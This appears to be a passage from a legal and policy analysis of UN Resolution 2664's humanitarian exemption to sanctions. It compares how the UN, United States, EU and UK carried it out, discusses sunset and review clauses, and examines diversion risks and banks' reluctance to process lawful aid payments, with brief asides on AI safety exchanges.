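The change from fourteen votes in favour and one abstention in 2022 to fifteen in favour in 2024 doesn't show that the trial period persuaded anyone, because India, which had abstained, was no longer on the Council. Kenya, which had also had doubts, had left too. Of the three doubters that remained, Russia still wanted a limit, France asked only for better reporting, and China welcomed the indefinite extension, which its delegate said would give aid groups "more certainty". The trial period may have won over France and China, though the changes to the text and the general success of Resolution 2664 could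 also explain their votes.

Resolution 2761 also made the exemption for the 1267 regime harder to end. Before it, Russia could have ended the exemption alone by vetoing its renewal in December 2024. Now Russia would need eight other votes and no veto from the other four permanent members.

### Review without an end date

Supporters of sunset clauses want the people who made a rule to reconsider it using evidence. A drafter can require this without making the exemption expire, by including a review duty. Somebody must then examine the exemption on a fixed date and report on it, but the exemption continues unless the Council votes to change it.

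Resolution 2664 already provides a modest form of review that is not tied to an end date. The Security Council asked the UN's Emergency Relief Coordinator, who heads its humanitarian office, to brief the sanctions committees every year on the aid that relies on the exemption. This duty applied both to the thirteen regimes where the exemption had no time limit and to the 1267 regime, where it had one. Resolution 2761 kept the briefings for the 1267 regime when it removed that limit.

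A delay does much less damage when an exemption only has to be reviewed than when it has to be renewed. A review due during the 2026 deadlock over committee chairs might have slipped to the following year, which would have been inconvenient. If an exemption had needed renewal and the members had been equally unable to agree, aid groups would have lost their legal protection.

The drawback of a review is that everyone can ignore it, including the committee that hears the briefing. In 2024, the approaching end date focused attention in a way that an annual briefing probably would not have. The drafter can build some of that pressure into the review by naming who must carry it out, listing the evidence it must cover, requiring publication, and obliging the Council to meet on the findings within a set number of weeks. Any member that wanted to end or narrow the exemption could propose that at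 the meeting, but it would need the votes.

This offers a doubtful permanent member less than a sunset clause does, because the member could force a debate but could no longer end the exemption alone. Galbraith describes another device that might win its vote, a "trigger termination", in which the Council writes into a resolution that some other body or group of states can end it. The drafter has to decide who can trigger the termination, what they must find or believe first, and how long the rule stays in force afterwards.

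The best-known example is the snapback mechanism on Iran. Any state in the 2015 nuclear deal could trigger it if it believed another party was seriously breaking its commitments, and the earlier sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council decided otherwise. Galbraith thought this lawful, "though with little room to spare", and expected governments to use such powers seldom, partly because of the political consequences.

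A trigger that easy would be worse for an aid exemption than a sunset clause, because one hostile government could end the exemption without waiting for a renewal date. If states then disputed the result, as they have over Iran since 2025, banks would have to guess whether the exemption still existed, and most would probably stop the payment.

A trigger that is harder to pull would be safer. Galbraith mentions requiring two permanent members, or a majority of the Council, to act together. Caron originally proposed letting a large majority end a resolution even if a permanent member objected. Applied to an aid exemption, his rule might let twelve of the fifteen members end it if they found serious abuse. That would give a government like India some assurance that a single permanent member could not keep a badly abused exemption in force. It would also prevent any one government from ending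 the exemption over an unrelated quarrel. But the permanent members would have to give up their reverse veto, and those that value the exemption most might not agree.

If a drafter still can't get enough votes without a sunset clause, she can make the clause less risky. A two-year term halves the number of renewal votes that could fail, compared with a one-year term. Protecting contracts signed before the end date would let a charity finish building a clinic even if the Council failed to renew the exemption.

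She should also avoid relying on a promise to revisit the matter. In Resolution 2664, the Council stated its "intent to make a decision" on the 1267 regime before the two years ran out. That promise did not oblige any member to vote for renewal, and the exemption would have lapsed if the members had failed to agree. A safer clause would keep the exemption in force until the Council had voted on a proposal to end it.

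## Carrying the exemption into United States and European Union law

Resolution 2664 binds governments, so a charity or a bank gains little from it until its own government changes the law. The United States did so within eleven days. The European Union began two months later and took another year to extend the exemption to its terrorism list. Both also exempted aid from many of their autonomous sanctions, which the resolution did not require. But they used very different legal instruments, and an American exemption is much easier to withdraw than a European one.

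### Four kinds of American license

On 20 December 2022, the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the part of the US Treasury that runs most American financial sanctions, announced two rules, which it published in the Federal Register the next day. The Treasury presented them in *Treasury Implements Historic Humanitarian Sanctions Exceptions* (2022) as a standard baseline for sanctions programs that previously had no humanitarian exceptions. It had recommended something similar in an October 2021 review of its sanctions, so the UN vote probably hastened a change it already wanted.

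OFAC used general licenses, which are published permissions that anyone who meets the conditions may use without applying. For an aid group this works much like a UN exemption, since no official looks at the project beforehand. OFAC sorts the licenses into four categories:

- the official business of the US government;
- the official business of certain international organisations;
- certain noncommercial work by non-governmental organisations (NGOs);
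- food, medicine and medical devices for personal use.

The license for international organisations covers the UN and its agencies, including the World Bank. The version in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) also names the Red Cross bodies and two health funds, Gavi and the Global Fund. Unlike Resolution 2664, it protects these organisations' contractors as well as their employees and grantees, as OFAC confirms in its guidance.

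The food and medicine license covers supplies to a listed individual only in quantities that one person would use. A listed minister can receive insulin or a software update for his pacemaker, but sending a shipload of grain to a hungry province requires one of the other licenses.

### What an NGO may do

The NGO license authorises all transactions "ordinarily incident and necessary to" an NGO's work, if the work is noncommercial, is designed to benefit civilians directly and belongs to one of six categories. OFAC (2022) lists these as humanitarian projects, democracy building, education, development projects, environmental protection, and peacebuilding together with disarmament programs. The American license covers a charity that trains election monitors, for example, but the charity could hardly rely on the UN exemption, which covers only humanitarian assistance and support for basic human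 needs.

The license also settles some of the doubt Resolution 2664 leaves about teachers' salaries. OFAC explicitly included education, so an American charity can pay teachers, at least if it pays them directly and not through a listed ministry.

OFAC's examples of educational work are "combating illiteracy, increasing access to education, international exchanges, and assisting education reform projects", so American sanctions law already has a standing permission for some international exchanges. But OFAC did not define "international exchanges", and the phrase appears in a list about schooling, so a cautious lawyer would probably take it to cover students and teachers rather than engineers testing an AI model. A non-profit that flew biologists to a safety workshop could make a reasonable argument that the trip was educational work, or conflict prevention, which OFAC also lists.

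A company could not make that argument, because the license covers only NGOs. Engineers who find a broken safeguard and call their Chinese competitor would need another legal basis. A US government institute that tests a model with a foreign counterpart has a better claim in any sanctions program that includes a license for official government business.

### The flour convoy under American law

The NGO license has two main conditions. The NGO must not be a listed person, and the license does not cover a transfer of funds if the sender or the bank knows, or has reason to know, that the intended beneficiary is listed. OFAC made an exception for taxes, fees, import duties, permits, licenses and public utility services.

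That exception covers the 40-dollar road toll almost explicitly, because a toll is a fee and the license does not require a recognised government to collect it. The license would also protect the small, privately funded charity whose truck breached the UN freeze, because OFAC does not require an NGO to have government funding or take part in a UN plan.

Under Resolution 2664, a covered charity may buy flour from a listed trader if the purchase is necessary, for instance because nobody else in the district sells flour. But the American license does not authorise the payment, since the price of flour is not a tax, a fee or a utility bill. The charity would have to apply for a specific license, the American form of case-by-case approval. If the trader is on the UN list, this looks like a gap in how the United States carried out the resolution.

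The Security Council restricted who may use its exemption but allowed "necessary" payments without specifying which kinds qualify. OFAC covered almost any NGO but listed the kinds of payment that may go to a sanctioned person. A list is easier to apply at a checkpoint or a bank counter, but it leaves out any unavoidable payment of a kind that nobody thought to include.

### Programs with and without the license

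OFAC named 29 sets of regulations in the NGO rule. Some carry out UN sanctions, such as those on Somalia, while others, such as those on Zimbabwe, Belarus and narcotics traffickers, do not correspond to any UN freeze. *The Treasury Department Implements Security Council Resolution Establishing a Humanitarian Carveout* (2023), a note in the *American Journal of International Law*, points out that the rules go beyond the resolution in this respect but do not affect sanctions run by other agencies, such as the Department of Commerce. A charity sending a controlled water pump or computer may therefore still need a Commerce license.

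The NGO rule left out the regulations on North Korea, Myanmar and Ethiopia, as well as the main trade embargo on Iran. These omissions do not necessarily mean that aid is illegal, because OFAC was filling gaps and several of the omitted programs already had their own humanitarian licenses. OFAC says in its guidance that it did not amend the existing licenses for Iran, Syria and Crimea and that people could keep using them. It also warns that the conditions differ from program to program, so an aid group that works in five countries may have to check five texts.

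The United States also has no equivalent of paragraph 4 of Resolution 2664, which exempts aid from future freezes by default. OFAC has to add the license to each set of regulations separately and can omit it by mistake. In its 2022 rule, OFAC announced an NGO license for the Western Balkans program but left out the text, which it added on 26 April 2023, according to *New OFAC amendment incorporates humanitarian-related general license into Western Balkan sanctions regulations* (2023), a note by the American law firm Willkie. For four months, NGOs in that program lacked a protection that OFAC had announced and presumably intended.

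### Revocable "at any time"

The four licenses are standing exemptions in the sense that none has an end date, but OFAC can end them on its own. Under *Amendment, modification, or revocation* (1998), a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, licenses "may be amended, modified or revoked at any time" unless another law prevents it.

OFAC can also exclude someone from a license without revoking it. In the Belarus program, *Exclusion from licenses* (2023), another section of the code, reserves OFAC's right to exclude any person, property or transaction from any license. The exclusion binds people once they know or should know about it. A charity could therefore lose its protection while other charities kept theirs.

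American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and wait before the rule takes effect, but the law makes an exception for rules that involve foreign affairs. OFAC used that exception in 2022 and could use it again to revoke the licenses. A Treasury official can sign a revocation and publish it the same week, whereas a government that wants to end the UN exemption needs nine votes and no veto.

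The same procedure let the United States act eleven days after the UN vote. An agency that can grant a license without a vote or a hearing can respond to a famine, or to an unforeseen legal problem, faster than a legislature can. Treasury couldn't revoke a statute, but Congress might take years to pass one, and it would be hard to correct.

### The protection for donations

Congress has given one kind of aid a firmer basis, a statutory exemption that OFAC officials cannot revoke. Most American sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president block foreign transactions after declaring a national emergency. In the text of the act that OFAC publishes, Congress withheld the power to prohibit donations of articles "such as food, clothing, and medicine" meant to relieve human suffering.

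The protection covers donated articles, such as flour, but not money, so it does not cover tolls paid to deliver them. A president may also prohibit the donations after determining that they would seriously impair his ability to deal with the emergency, that they are made in response to coercion, or that they would endanger American forces.

Presidents have come to use the override routinely. George W. Bush included such a determination in Executive Order 13224 of September 2001, the basis for much of the American terrorism sanctions program, and later presidents have put similar paragraphs into many of their sanctions orders. Under those programs, donors again depend on OFAC's licenses. An override that needs only a president's own finding will probably be used before anyone knows whether a donation would do harm.

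In the same part of the Act, Congress also barred the president from regulating "personal communication" that transfers nothing of value, and it included no override for this exemption. The engineers' call about a broken safeguard fits this exemption better than anything in the NGO license. It is less clear whether their attachment qualifies, because test results and a suggested fix may well have value.

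### What the UN duty adds

If OFAC revoked its licenses for Somalia, aid groups would lose their protection under American law. But the United States would still owe other UN members a duty not to treat covered aid as a breach of the Security Council's asset freeze on Al-Shabaab, so it would have to permit that aid in some other way. Officials who want to keep the licenses could cite this duty, and other governments could complain if the United States breached it. An aid group could do little with it alone, because the United States could veto any response by the Council, and an American court would probably not enforce the Council's resolution against Treasury at a charity's request.

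The duty covers only persons the UN has listed, because the exemption limits only the Security Council's own orders to freeze assets. When the United States freezes a Belarusian official's assets, it is not carrying out a UN order, so the resolution does not limit that freeze.

OFAC therefore licensed much that the UN does not require. It could withdraw the license for Belarus, or exclude privately funded charities everywhere, without breaching Resolution 2664. It would also be free to withdraw any license for contact with an AI laboratory in a rival state, since the Security Council is very unlikely to list such a laboratory.

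### American licenses in 2025 and 2026

The 2022 licenses appear to have remained in force after the change of administration in January 2025. In February 2026 the Code of Federal Regulations still contained the licenses for NGOs and international organisations in the program on trade in weapons of mass destruction. OFAC amended 39 parts of its regulations in July 2026, but *Updating Website and Contact Information, and Authorizations for Payments for Legal Services* (2026) describes no changes to the humanitarian licenses. It describes updates to web addresses and telephone numbers, corrections of typographical errors, and changes to the rules on paying lawyers. OFAC's running list, *Selected General Licenses Issued*, still included the 2021 humanitarian licenses for Afghanistan in June 2026.

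OFAC narrowed or ended several other licenses in these two years. In March 2025, after the Trump administration designated Yemen's Houthis as a foreign terrorist organisation, OFAC reissued licenses for food, medicine and personal remittances to fit the new designation, according to Export Compliance Daily's *OFAC Revises, Begins Winding Down Houthi-Related General Licenses* (2025). The new fuel license was more restrictive. It covered refined petroleum only if a ship had loaded it before a cut-off date in March, according to PolicyRisk's *Treasury Refreshes Six Licenses for Transactions Tied to Terrorism Sanctions*.

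The Iranian case bears more directly on scientific contact. On 24 August 2026, OFAC suspended five general licenses for Iran indefinitely. OFAC's *Suspension of Certain Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations General Licenses* (2026) names them as the licenses for:

- educational activities by Americans in third countries;
- personal remittances;
- services related to conferences in the United States or third countries;
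- sports exchanges;
- academic exchanges and some educational services.

Before the suspension, Iranians could attend public conferences in the United States, and American and Iranian universities could exchange students, offer scholarships and online courses, and do academic research together, according to *Treasury Launches New Broad Iran Sanctions Initiative and Expands Secondary Sanctions Risk*, by the law firm Steptoe. OFAC gave everyone fifteen days, until 8 September, to wind down. In *OFAC Suspends Key Iran-Related Authorizations Affecting Academic Activities* (2026), the University of California told its staff that activities under the five licenses had to stop by then. Anyone who wants to continue can apply for a specific license, so the suspension turned a general permission back into case-by-case approval.

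OFAC (2026) cited, among other reasons, Iran's rebuilding of its conventional and nuclear weapons programs, its attempts to make money from the Strait of Hormuz and its support for armed proxies. These are complaints about the Iranian state, not about anything students or conference speakers had done. In *U.S. continues to ratchet up sanctions against trade with Iran*, the law firm Davis Polk expected further suspensions if the conflict with Iran stayed unresolved.

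The suspended licenses had been in place for a long time. The one for academic exchanges, published in 2014, remained in force through three changes of president and several crises without needing renewal. OFAC suspended it during an acute conflict, when an AI safety exchange would most need protection. The five suspended licenses did not include Iran's separate NGO license. This suggests that officials find it harder to withdraw permission for relief work than for conferences and research, although the suspension of family remittances shows that a sympathetic purpose does not always protect a license.

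A license can also end because it is no longer needed. In September 2026 OFAC removed a Syria-specific license from its regulations on governments that the United States designates as sponsors of terrorism. Mr. Sanctions' *September 24, 2026* (2026), a post on a sanctions blog, quotes OFAC's explanation that Syria was no longer designated and the license was no longer necessary. The number of revoked licenses is therefore a poor measure of how secure licenses are.

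### The European Union's change of mind

The Council of the European Union, made up of ministers from the 27 member states, adopts EU sanctions. Before 2023 it had written only a few humanitarian exemptions, preferring derogations, the European name for case-by-case approval by a national authority. *Unblocking aid* (Huvé, Moulin and Ferraro, 2024) gives two reasons. Officials doubted that their sanctions did much harm to aid, and they feared that exemptions would help listed persons evade the freeze. Huvé, Moulin and Ferraro work for the International Committee of the Red Cross, which campaigned for the exemptions, but they present the governments' concerns clearly.

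Apart from a temporary exemption for Syria, the EU Council first added the humanitarian exemption to sanctions regimes where it was required to, and later to regimes where it had discretion.

| Date | Regimes that gained the exemption | Did Resolution 2664 require it? |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February 2023 | Six that copy UN sanctions, such as Somalia, Yemen and Haiti | Yes |
| 31 March 2023 | Eight that add EU listings to UN ones, such as North Korea and Libya | Only for UN-listed persons |
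| October 2023 | New autonomous regimes for Niger and Sudan | No |
| 27 November 2023 | Ten existing autonomous regimes, including Lebanon, Myanmar and Venezuela | No |
| 19 February 2024 | The EU's terrorism list, for twelve months | Probably not |

In March 2023 the EU Council went further than Resolution 2664 required. In sanctions regimes such as the one on Libya, where the UN has listed some people and the EU has added others, the Council exempted aid involving either group. Otherwise, a charity could have lawfully paid a fee to an office controlled by a commander on the UN's list but committed an offence by paying a fee to one controlled by his deputy, whom only the EU had listed. According to Huvé and her colleagues, the Council covered both kinds of listing to avoid such a two-tier system.

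EU member states did not immediately extend the exemption to sanctions regimes without UN listings. They could not agree on a single exemption for all autonomous sanctions, so they considered each regime separately and renewed several in 2023 without one. They added a six-month exemption to the Syria sanctions in February 2023 and extended it twice. The exemptions in the Moldova sanctions and the sanctions on Iran's military support to Russia covered only a few organizations, mostly UN agencies and the Red Cross, and left out large NGOs.

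In October the EU included full exemptions in its new regimes for Niger and Sudan, and the November decision followed. Huvé and colleagues count 27 of the EU's 39 regimes that had an exemption modelled on Resolution 2664 by the end of 2023. That is impressive for a single year, but the EU's global human rights sanctions still had no such exemption. The EU also has no default for future regimes, so member states have to agree on the exemption again each time they create a regime.

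### Who may use the European exemption

The EU Council copied the UN's list of protected actors and lengthened it. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision amending certain Council Decisions concerning restrictive measures* (2023), the text adopted that November, adds:

- organisations that hold the EU's Humanitarian Partnership Certificate, which the EU grants to NGOs it has vetted as aid partners;
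- organisations that a member state has certified or recognised under its own procedures;
- the member states' own specialised agencies.

A small, privately funded charity can therefore qualify if its home government recognises it, even without a government grant or a place in a UN plan. This falls between the UN's list and the American license, under which nobody vets the NGO. A bank can still check on paper whether a charity qualifies, but the charity depends on whether its government has a recognition procedure and how strict that procedure is.

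An organisation that fails the test can ask a national authority for a derogation. Under the EU Council's rules, the request is treated as granted unless, within five working days, the authority refuses, asks for information or gives notice that it needs more time. An unanswered request usually leaves the applicant without permission, but under these rules a charity that applies on a Monday and hears nothing can normally pay the toll the following Monday.

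An official can pause the deadline by asking one question, and the clause sets no limit on the extra time, so a government could obstruct a project without ever refusing it. Still, the rule protects applicants against neglect, and it forces an official who wants to delay a project to put something in writing. A week's wait is bearable for a clinic's monthly tax bill but would be far too long for a warning about a broken AI safeguard.

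### Reviews, end dates and 27 vetoes

The EU Council set no end date for most of its exemptions but required regular reviews. Under the November 2023 decision, member states must review the exemptions at least every twelve months, and also when a member state, the European Commission or the EU's foreign policy chief urgently requests it after a fundamental change in circumstances. If they miss a review or cannot agree on its conclusions, the exemption continues. The decision also requires reviews under sanctions regimes that gained no new exemption, such as the one on Belarus, where the requirement covers an exception that already existed.

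Member states were more cautious about terrorism, as the Security Council had been with the 1267 regime. The EU's terrorism list dates from December 2001 and is separate from the UN's list of ISIL and Al-Qaida members. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2024/628* (2024) added an exemption to the EU list "for an initial period of 12 months", ending on 22 February 2025. Aid groups can now rely on the exemption only if a later amendment has extended it.

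The same decision sets an end date for the exemption but not for the derogation with its five-day deadline. If member states fail to renew the exemption, aid groups can still seek approval under the derogation instead of facing a complete ban. When the UN authorisation for aid crossings into Syria lapsed in 2023, the Security Council had provided no such fallback.

Because the EU Council adopts and amends these decisions unanimously, an end date is riskier in the EU than at the Security Council. If each government with a veto had an independent 1% chance of refusing a given renewal, the renewal would fail about 5% of the time with the Security Council's five vetoes (1 − 0.99^5) and about 24% of the time with the EU's 27 (1 − 0.99^27). The real risk in the EU is surely lower, since its members bargain with each other every week and a small state seldom blocks the rest alone. But a single government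 can still block a renewal, even over a dispute unrelated to aid.

The EU's unanimity rule protects an exemption that has no end date, because any one of the 27 member governments can block its repeal. In principle, such an exemption is harder to end than the UN exemption, which only the five permanent members of the Security Council can protect with a veto.

A government that dislikes an exemption can get around this protection when the sanctions come up for renewal. The EU's autonomous sanctions generally last for a limited term, and renewing them also requires unanimity, so the government can refuse to renew them unless the others agree to drop the exemption. That threat is credible only if the government would accept the sanctions lapsing. A government that supports the exemption can likewise refuse to renew the sanctions unless the exemption is kept.

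National authorities then have to apply the text, and they may disagree about what it means. Huvé and colleagues regard consistent interpretation across the 27 states as one of the main remaining tasks. A haulier that works for charities in France and Poland needs to know that "necessary" means the same thing in both countries.

### The United Kingdom's narrower course

The British exemption is about as broad as the EU's was by the spring of 2023. Global Sanctions' *UN Humanitarian Exemption* reports that it applies to seven regimes that carry out UN sanctions and to twelve that mix UN sanctions with British ones. Neither figure includes purely autonomous regimes. The government confirmed both figures in September 2024.

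The difference matters in a country such as Myanmar, on which the Security Council has never imposed sanctions. A French charity that has to pay a fee to an office run by a sanctioned general can use the EU's exemption. A British charity facing the same fee has to find another exception in British law or apply for a license, even though Britain has met its duty under Resolution 2664.

### The three exemptions compared

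| | United Nations | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures covered | Asset freezes by the Security Council and its committees, including future ones by default | OFAC programs whose regulations contain the licenses; not Commerce Department controls | Asset freezes in 27 of 39 regimes at the end of 2023; the terrorism list from February 2024 |
| Actors covered | UN bodies, international organisations, certain charities, and their staff and partners | The US government, certain international organisations, and any NGO that is not itself listed | The UN's list, plus organisations with an EU certificate or a member state's recognition, and state agencies |
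| Expiry | None since December 2024 | None | None in most regimes, with a review at least every twelve months; the terrorism-list exemption has an end date, first set at 22 February 2025 |
| Who can end it | Nine of the fifteen members, if no permanent member objects | OFAC alone | All 27 member states together; where there is an end date, any one of them by refusing renewal |
| By what act | A new resolution | A revocation, suspension or amendment, or an exclusion aimed at one person or transaction | A new EU Council decision, or no decision by the end date |

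## Preventing abuse and getting banks to rely on the exemption

A humanitarian exemption can fail in practice even when it is part of national law. A listed group may pose as a charity to use it, or a bank may refuse a real charity's legal transfer. Measures against abuse tend to make banks more reluctant, because each condition meant to exclude sham charities is another thing banks have to check for genuine ones too.

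### India's objection

India abstained on Resolution 2664. In *UNSC Resolution on Humanitarian Exemption for Sanctions Regimes*, its UN ambassador, Kamboj (2022), said that terrorist groups in India's neighbourhood, including some on the Council's list, had been "re-incarnating themselves" as aid organisations to evade sanctions, and that they used this cover to raise money and recruit fighters. She also feared that exemptions would help such groups gain political acceptance, which she called "mainstreaming".

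Kamboj named no groups, but press reports did. South Asia Monitor's *India sole country to abstain on UNSC resolution* mentions Al-Akhtar Trust International and Al Rashid Trust, which it describes as fronts for the militant groups Lashkar-e-Taiba and Jaish-e-Mohammed. Madhyamam's *Terrorist outfits rebranded as charities* covers an earlier Council debate where India made the same complaint, and describes the Falah-e-Insaniat Foundation, the charity wing of the Pakistani group Jamaat-ud-Dawa. The Council listed the group's leader, Hafiz Saeed, in December 2008, but Pakistan did not ban the group and its charity until 2019.

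Sham charities are therefore a real problem, but these examples predate the general exemption. They suggest that weak enforcement mattered more than any gap in the rules, because a government that tolerates a front organisation can leave it alone with or without an exemption. Kamboj herself complained that listed groups enjoyed "full state hospitality". An exemption could still make things worse by giving a front a legal defence in countries that would otherwise act against it.

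The list of actors in Resolution 2664 blocks the simplest form of this abuse, but it also includes the implementing partners of genuine charities. A front could win a contract to distribute a charity's flour, perhaps in a district that the charity's own staff cannot visit to check who receives it.

India had voted for the Afghan exemption a year earlier, when its ambassador, Tirumurti (2021), cited the severe hunger there in *UNSC Adoption of Resolution to grant exemption from sanctions for humanitarian assistance*. That exemption doesn't list the actors it covers, so in one respect it is looser than the one India declined to support. India's main concern in 2022 was probably the 1267 regime, which covers groups India accuses Pakistan of sheltering. It had asked for robust reporting standards and a "proactive role" for the Monitoring Team, the experts who assist the 1267 committee. Kamboj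 regretted that the final text did not fully meet these requests.

### Checks after the payment

Because Resolution 2664 lets money move without prior approval, the Council relied on later checks. According to the United Nations' *Adopting Resolution 2664 (2022), Security Council Approves Humanitarian Exemption* (2022), it made four arrangements:

- Aid groups should use "reasonable efforts" to minimise any benefit to listed persons that sanctions prohibit, including by vetting partners and managing risks better.
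- The UN's Emergency Relief Coordinator briefs each relevant sanctions committee, first after eleven months and then every twelve.
- Aid groups should supply information for these briefings within 60 days of a request.
- The committees monitor how states and aid groups apply the exemption, including any risk of diversion.

Debarre separates these benefits into diversion, such as gunmen stealing flour from a warehouse, and incidental benefits, such as the 40 dollars a driver pays an armed group at a checkpoint. A charity can reduce theft with better guards and stock records, but it has to pay the toll to use that road. A reasonable effort there might mean keeping the receipt, refusing to pay an additional "donation", or looking for another route.

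When the Council removed the time limit for the 1267 regime in December 2024, it also tightened this wording. Under Resolution 2761, aid groups working under that regime should use reasonable efforts to "eliminate or in any event minimize" the benefits, as the Global Observatory points out. The convoy can still pay the toll, which is a benefit, because the efforts only have to be reasonable and minimising is an acceptable second best. A requirement simply to eliminate benefits would stop the convoy. The Council did not make these efforts an explicit condition of the exemption in either resolution, so a charity that falls short probably keeps its legal protection. A cautious bank could still easily read the new wording as a stricter test.

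The Council also now requires the relief coordinator's briefings to the 1267 committee to cover the effect on aid recipients. It cited reported cases in which ISIL and Al-Qaida had used non-profit organisations as fronts to raise and move money, according to the United Nations.

Aid groups bear most of the burden of these checks. The Global Observatory's analysts call the data collection sensitive and resource-intensive, and argue that donors and others should share more of the risk. A charity that reports the name of a commander who charged it tolls may also lose access to his district or frighten off a donor. ICVA's *UN Security Council Resolution 2664* (2025), guidance from a network of aid organisations, discusses the risks NGOs take by participating in the reporting.

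### The evidence on diversion

By late 2024, nobody had publicly traced any diversion to the exemption. Debarre states this finding most fully in her Irish-funded brief for the International Peace Institute. She also found no reported evidence of a significant rise in incidental benefits, and she reports that aid groups, states and UN sanctions experts had all seen no such evidence. She drew on roundtables and private interviews, mostly with people she does not name. Her findings therefore reflect what people in the field were willing to say, which is weaker evidence than auditing projects or tracing funds would provide.

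UN officials were more guarded in their own briefings. On 7 November 2024, the UN's humanitarian office told the sanctions committee for Sudan that it had received no report of funds or diverted aid reaching listed persons, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Sanctions Committee Concerning Sudan Receives Briefing* (2024). But the office acknowledged "existing incidents of aid diversion" and did not rule out that listed persons had benefited from them indirectly. Two weeks later, it gave the committee for the Central African Republic the same assurance and caveat in almost the same words, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Committee Pursuant to Resolution 2745 (2024) Receives Briefing* (2024).

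A lack of reports is weak evidence that diversion is rare, because the people best placed to report it have reasons to keep quiet. A charity that admits losing flour to a listed group may lose its donors and its bank account. When sacks disappear from a warehouse, the charity often can't tell who ended up with them. Without a reliable count from before 2022, it is also hard to say whether the exemption made diversion more common.

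The finding still deserves some weight. Before the exemption, a charity that disclosed a toll was admitting to a possible offence, and Debarre describes the culture among aid groups as "don't ask, don't tell". Aid groups can now discuss such payments more openly, so some abuse should have been easier to spot. Governments that distrusted the exemption also had a motive to look for cases. In the December 2024 UN Security Council debate, Russia's delegate warned about non-profits that finance terrorism but cited no case of anyone using the exemption to do so. Someone would probably have raised a large, blatant abuse in that debate, but small, steady losses might have gone unmentioned.

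India's proposal would have produced better evidence, because a Monitoring Team that had been told to look for abuse and found none would be worth more as evidence than a lack of complaints from aid groups. The team has kept reporting since Debarre wrote, and anyone who relies on her finding should compare it with later reports, such as the UN Security Council's *Thirty-seventh report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team* (2026), which uses information received up to 15 December 2025. The UN Security Council's *Letter dated 3 February 2026 from the President of the Security Council* (2026) records that the Council's president had to forward that report because of the deadlock over committee chairs.

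None of these checks deals with Kamboj's worry about "mainstreaming". When a charity negotiates with a listed group and pays its fees, it treats the group somewhat like a government, even if it accounts for every dollar. The Council accepted that drawback when it allowed the payments.

### Why a bank refuses a lawful payment

Banks can refuse lawful business, and they often have little financial reason to accept aid transfers. Suppose a charity asks its bank to send $50,000 to Yemen. The bank would earn a $50 fee but face a $5 million penalty if the payment turned out to break the law. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how the bank might reason.

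| Situation | Fee | Cost of checking | Chance of a penalty | Average cost of penalties | Result for the bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exemption, quick check | $50 | $30 | 1 in 50,000 | $100 | −$80 |
| Exemption, quick check | $50 | $30 | 1 in 1,000,000 | $5 | +$15 |
| Exemption, three-hour check | $50 | $150 | 1 in 1,000,000 | $5 | −$105 |

In this example the exemption removes nearly all the legal risk, so the transfer becomes worth making. But if a compliance officer needs three hours to confirm that the charity takes part in a UN plan and that the payment is "necessary", the bank loses more than it would have lost on the illegal payment, so even a legally perfect exemption can be too expensive to use. A cloud company would face a similar calculation if two governments asked it to host a joint AI safety test for a small fee.

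Banks usually face a harder decision than this. Bad publicity can cost a bank far more than a fee, even if no regulator fines it. The bank also has to obey laws on money laundering and terrorist financing that have no humanitarian exemption. Debarre counts these laws among the main causes of over-compliance. In the United States, the Charity & Security Network, a group that represents non-profits, warns that people can still be liable under the criminal statute on "material support" for terrorism.

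International transfers often pass through several banks, and any of them can stop the money. If a payment passes through four banks and each accepts 90% of such payments, only about 66% will arrive (0.9^4), assuming the banks decide independently. A charity may persuade its own bank and never learn which of the others objected.

Banks refuse some payments for reasons that have little to do with sanctions law. Spencer and Alderson (2025), in *Financial access challenges specific to non-profit organisations, notably local and faith-based organisations*, describe bank systems that flag a payment when a word such as "Islamic" appears with the name of a high-risk region or group. A new exemption will not stop these flags unless the bank also reprograms its software.

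### How banks behaved after 2022

The best-known figures come from the Norwegian Refugee Council, a large aid organisation. In the months after the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 2664, banks investigated 40% fewer of the organisation's payments. By November 2023, however, it reported that de-risking had risen by 300%. Debarre, who gives both figures, attributes the fall partly to the resolution. She thinks the later rise probably came from outside events and the practices of some intermediary banks that carry international payments.

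The 40% fall and the 300% rise can't be combined, because one measures de-risking, which includes outright refusals, and the other measures investigations. Debarre also doesn't give the underlying counts. Both figures come from remarks at a single roundtable in June 2024. They suggest only that one organisation's banks became easier to deal with for a time and then more difficult again, while the exemption stayed the same.

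A broader survey of non-profits about the exemption, which ICVA conducted in October 2024, is less encouraging. Spencer and Alderson report that 80% of respondents knew of Resolution 2664, but only 10% had noticed any change in the difficulties of transferring funds. More than half were unsure whether it had affected their work. Lack of awareness among non-profits was evidently not the main obstacle. When asked about financial barriers, 65% cited complex regulations and inconsistent implementation.

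Some local reports are also positive. Debarre describes an organisation in Yemen that got blocked payments released quickly by explaining the exemptions to the bank's head of compliance. In Libya and north-west Syria, money-transfer companies that had turned aid groups away began to accept them. Medicine suppliers and hauliers in Yemen became easier to hire, which gave at least one charity more choice and helped lower its costs.

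These successes are compatible with the survey if the exemption mainly helps organisations that can argue their case. A large charity has lawyers who can call a bank's compliance department, while a local one may not have an account. Spencer and Alderson quote a Syrian women's peacebuilding group that set up offices in several countries but could open only one bank account. When the Muslim Charities Forum surveyed its members, 68% of Muslim-led charities had trouble opening accounts and 42% had at some point lost banking services entirely. The Forum's survey did not measure the effect of Resolution 2664, but it shows how much over-compliance the exemption would have to overcome. Small local groups also have the weakest claim to the exemption, since many qualify only while they work as another organisation's partner.

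The Human Security Collective, a Dutch organisation, reached a similar view in a study commissioned by the Netherlands' foreign ministry. The study found that inconsistent implementation, especially by financial institutions, created significant barriers to aid, according to *UN Security Council Adopts Humanitarian Carve-Out*, by the Global NPO Coalition on FATF. The Collective co-chairs that coalition, which campaigned to keep the exemption for the 1267 regime, so one might have expected it to stress the exemption's successes.

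Donors over-comply too, which gives banks little reason to take more risk than the government funding a project. Some donors have relaxed their contracts since 2022, for example by no longer requiring charities to screen aid recipients against sanctions lists. But the Global Observatory's *One Year On* (2023) reports that, a year after the resolution, NGOs said restrictive clauses had not really changed, and some feared that donors were adding stricter ones.

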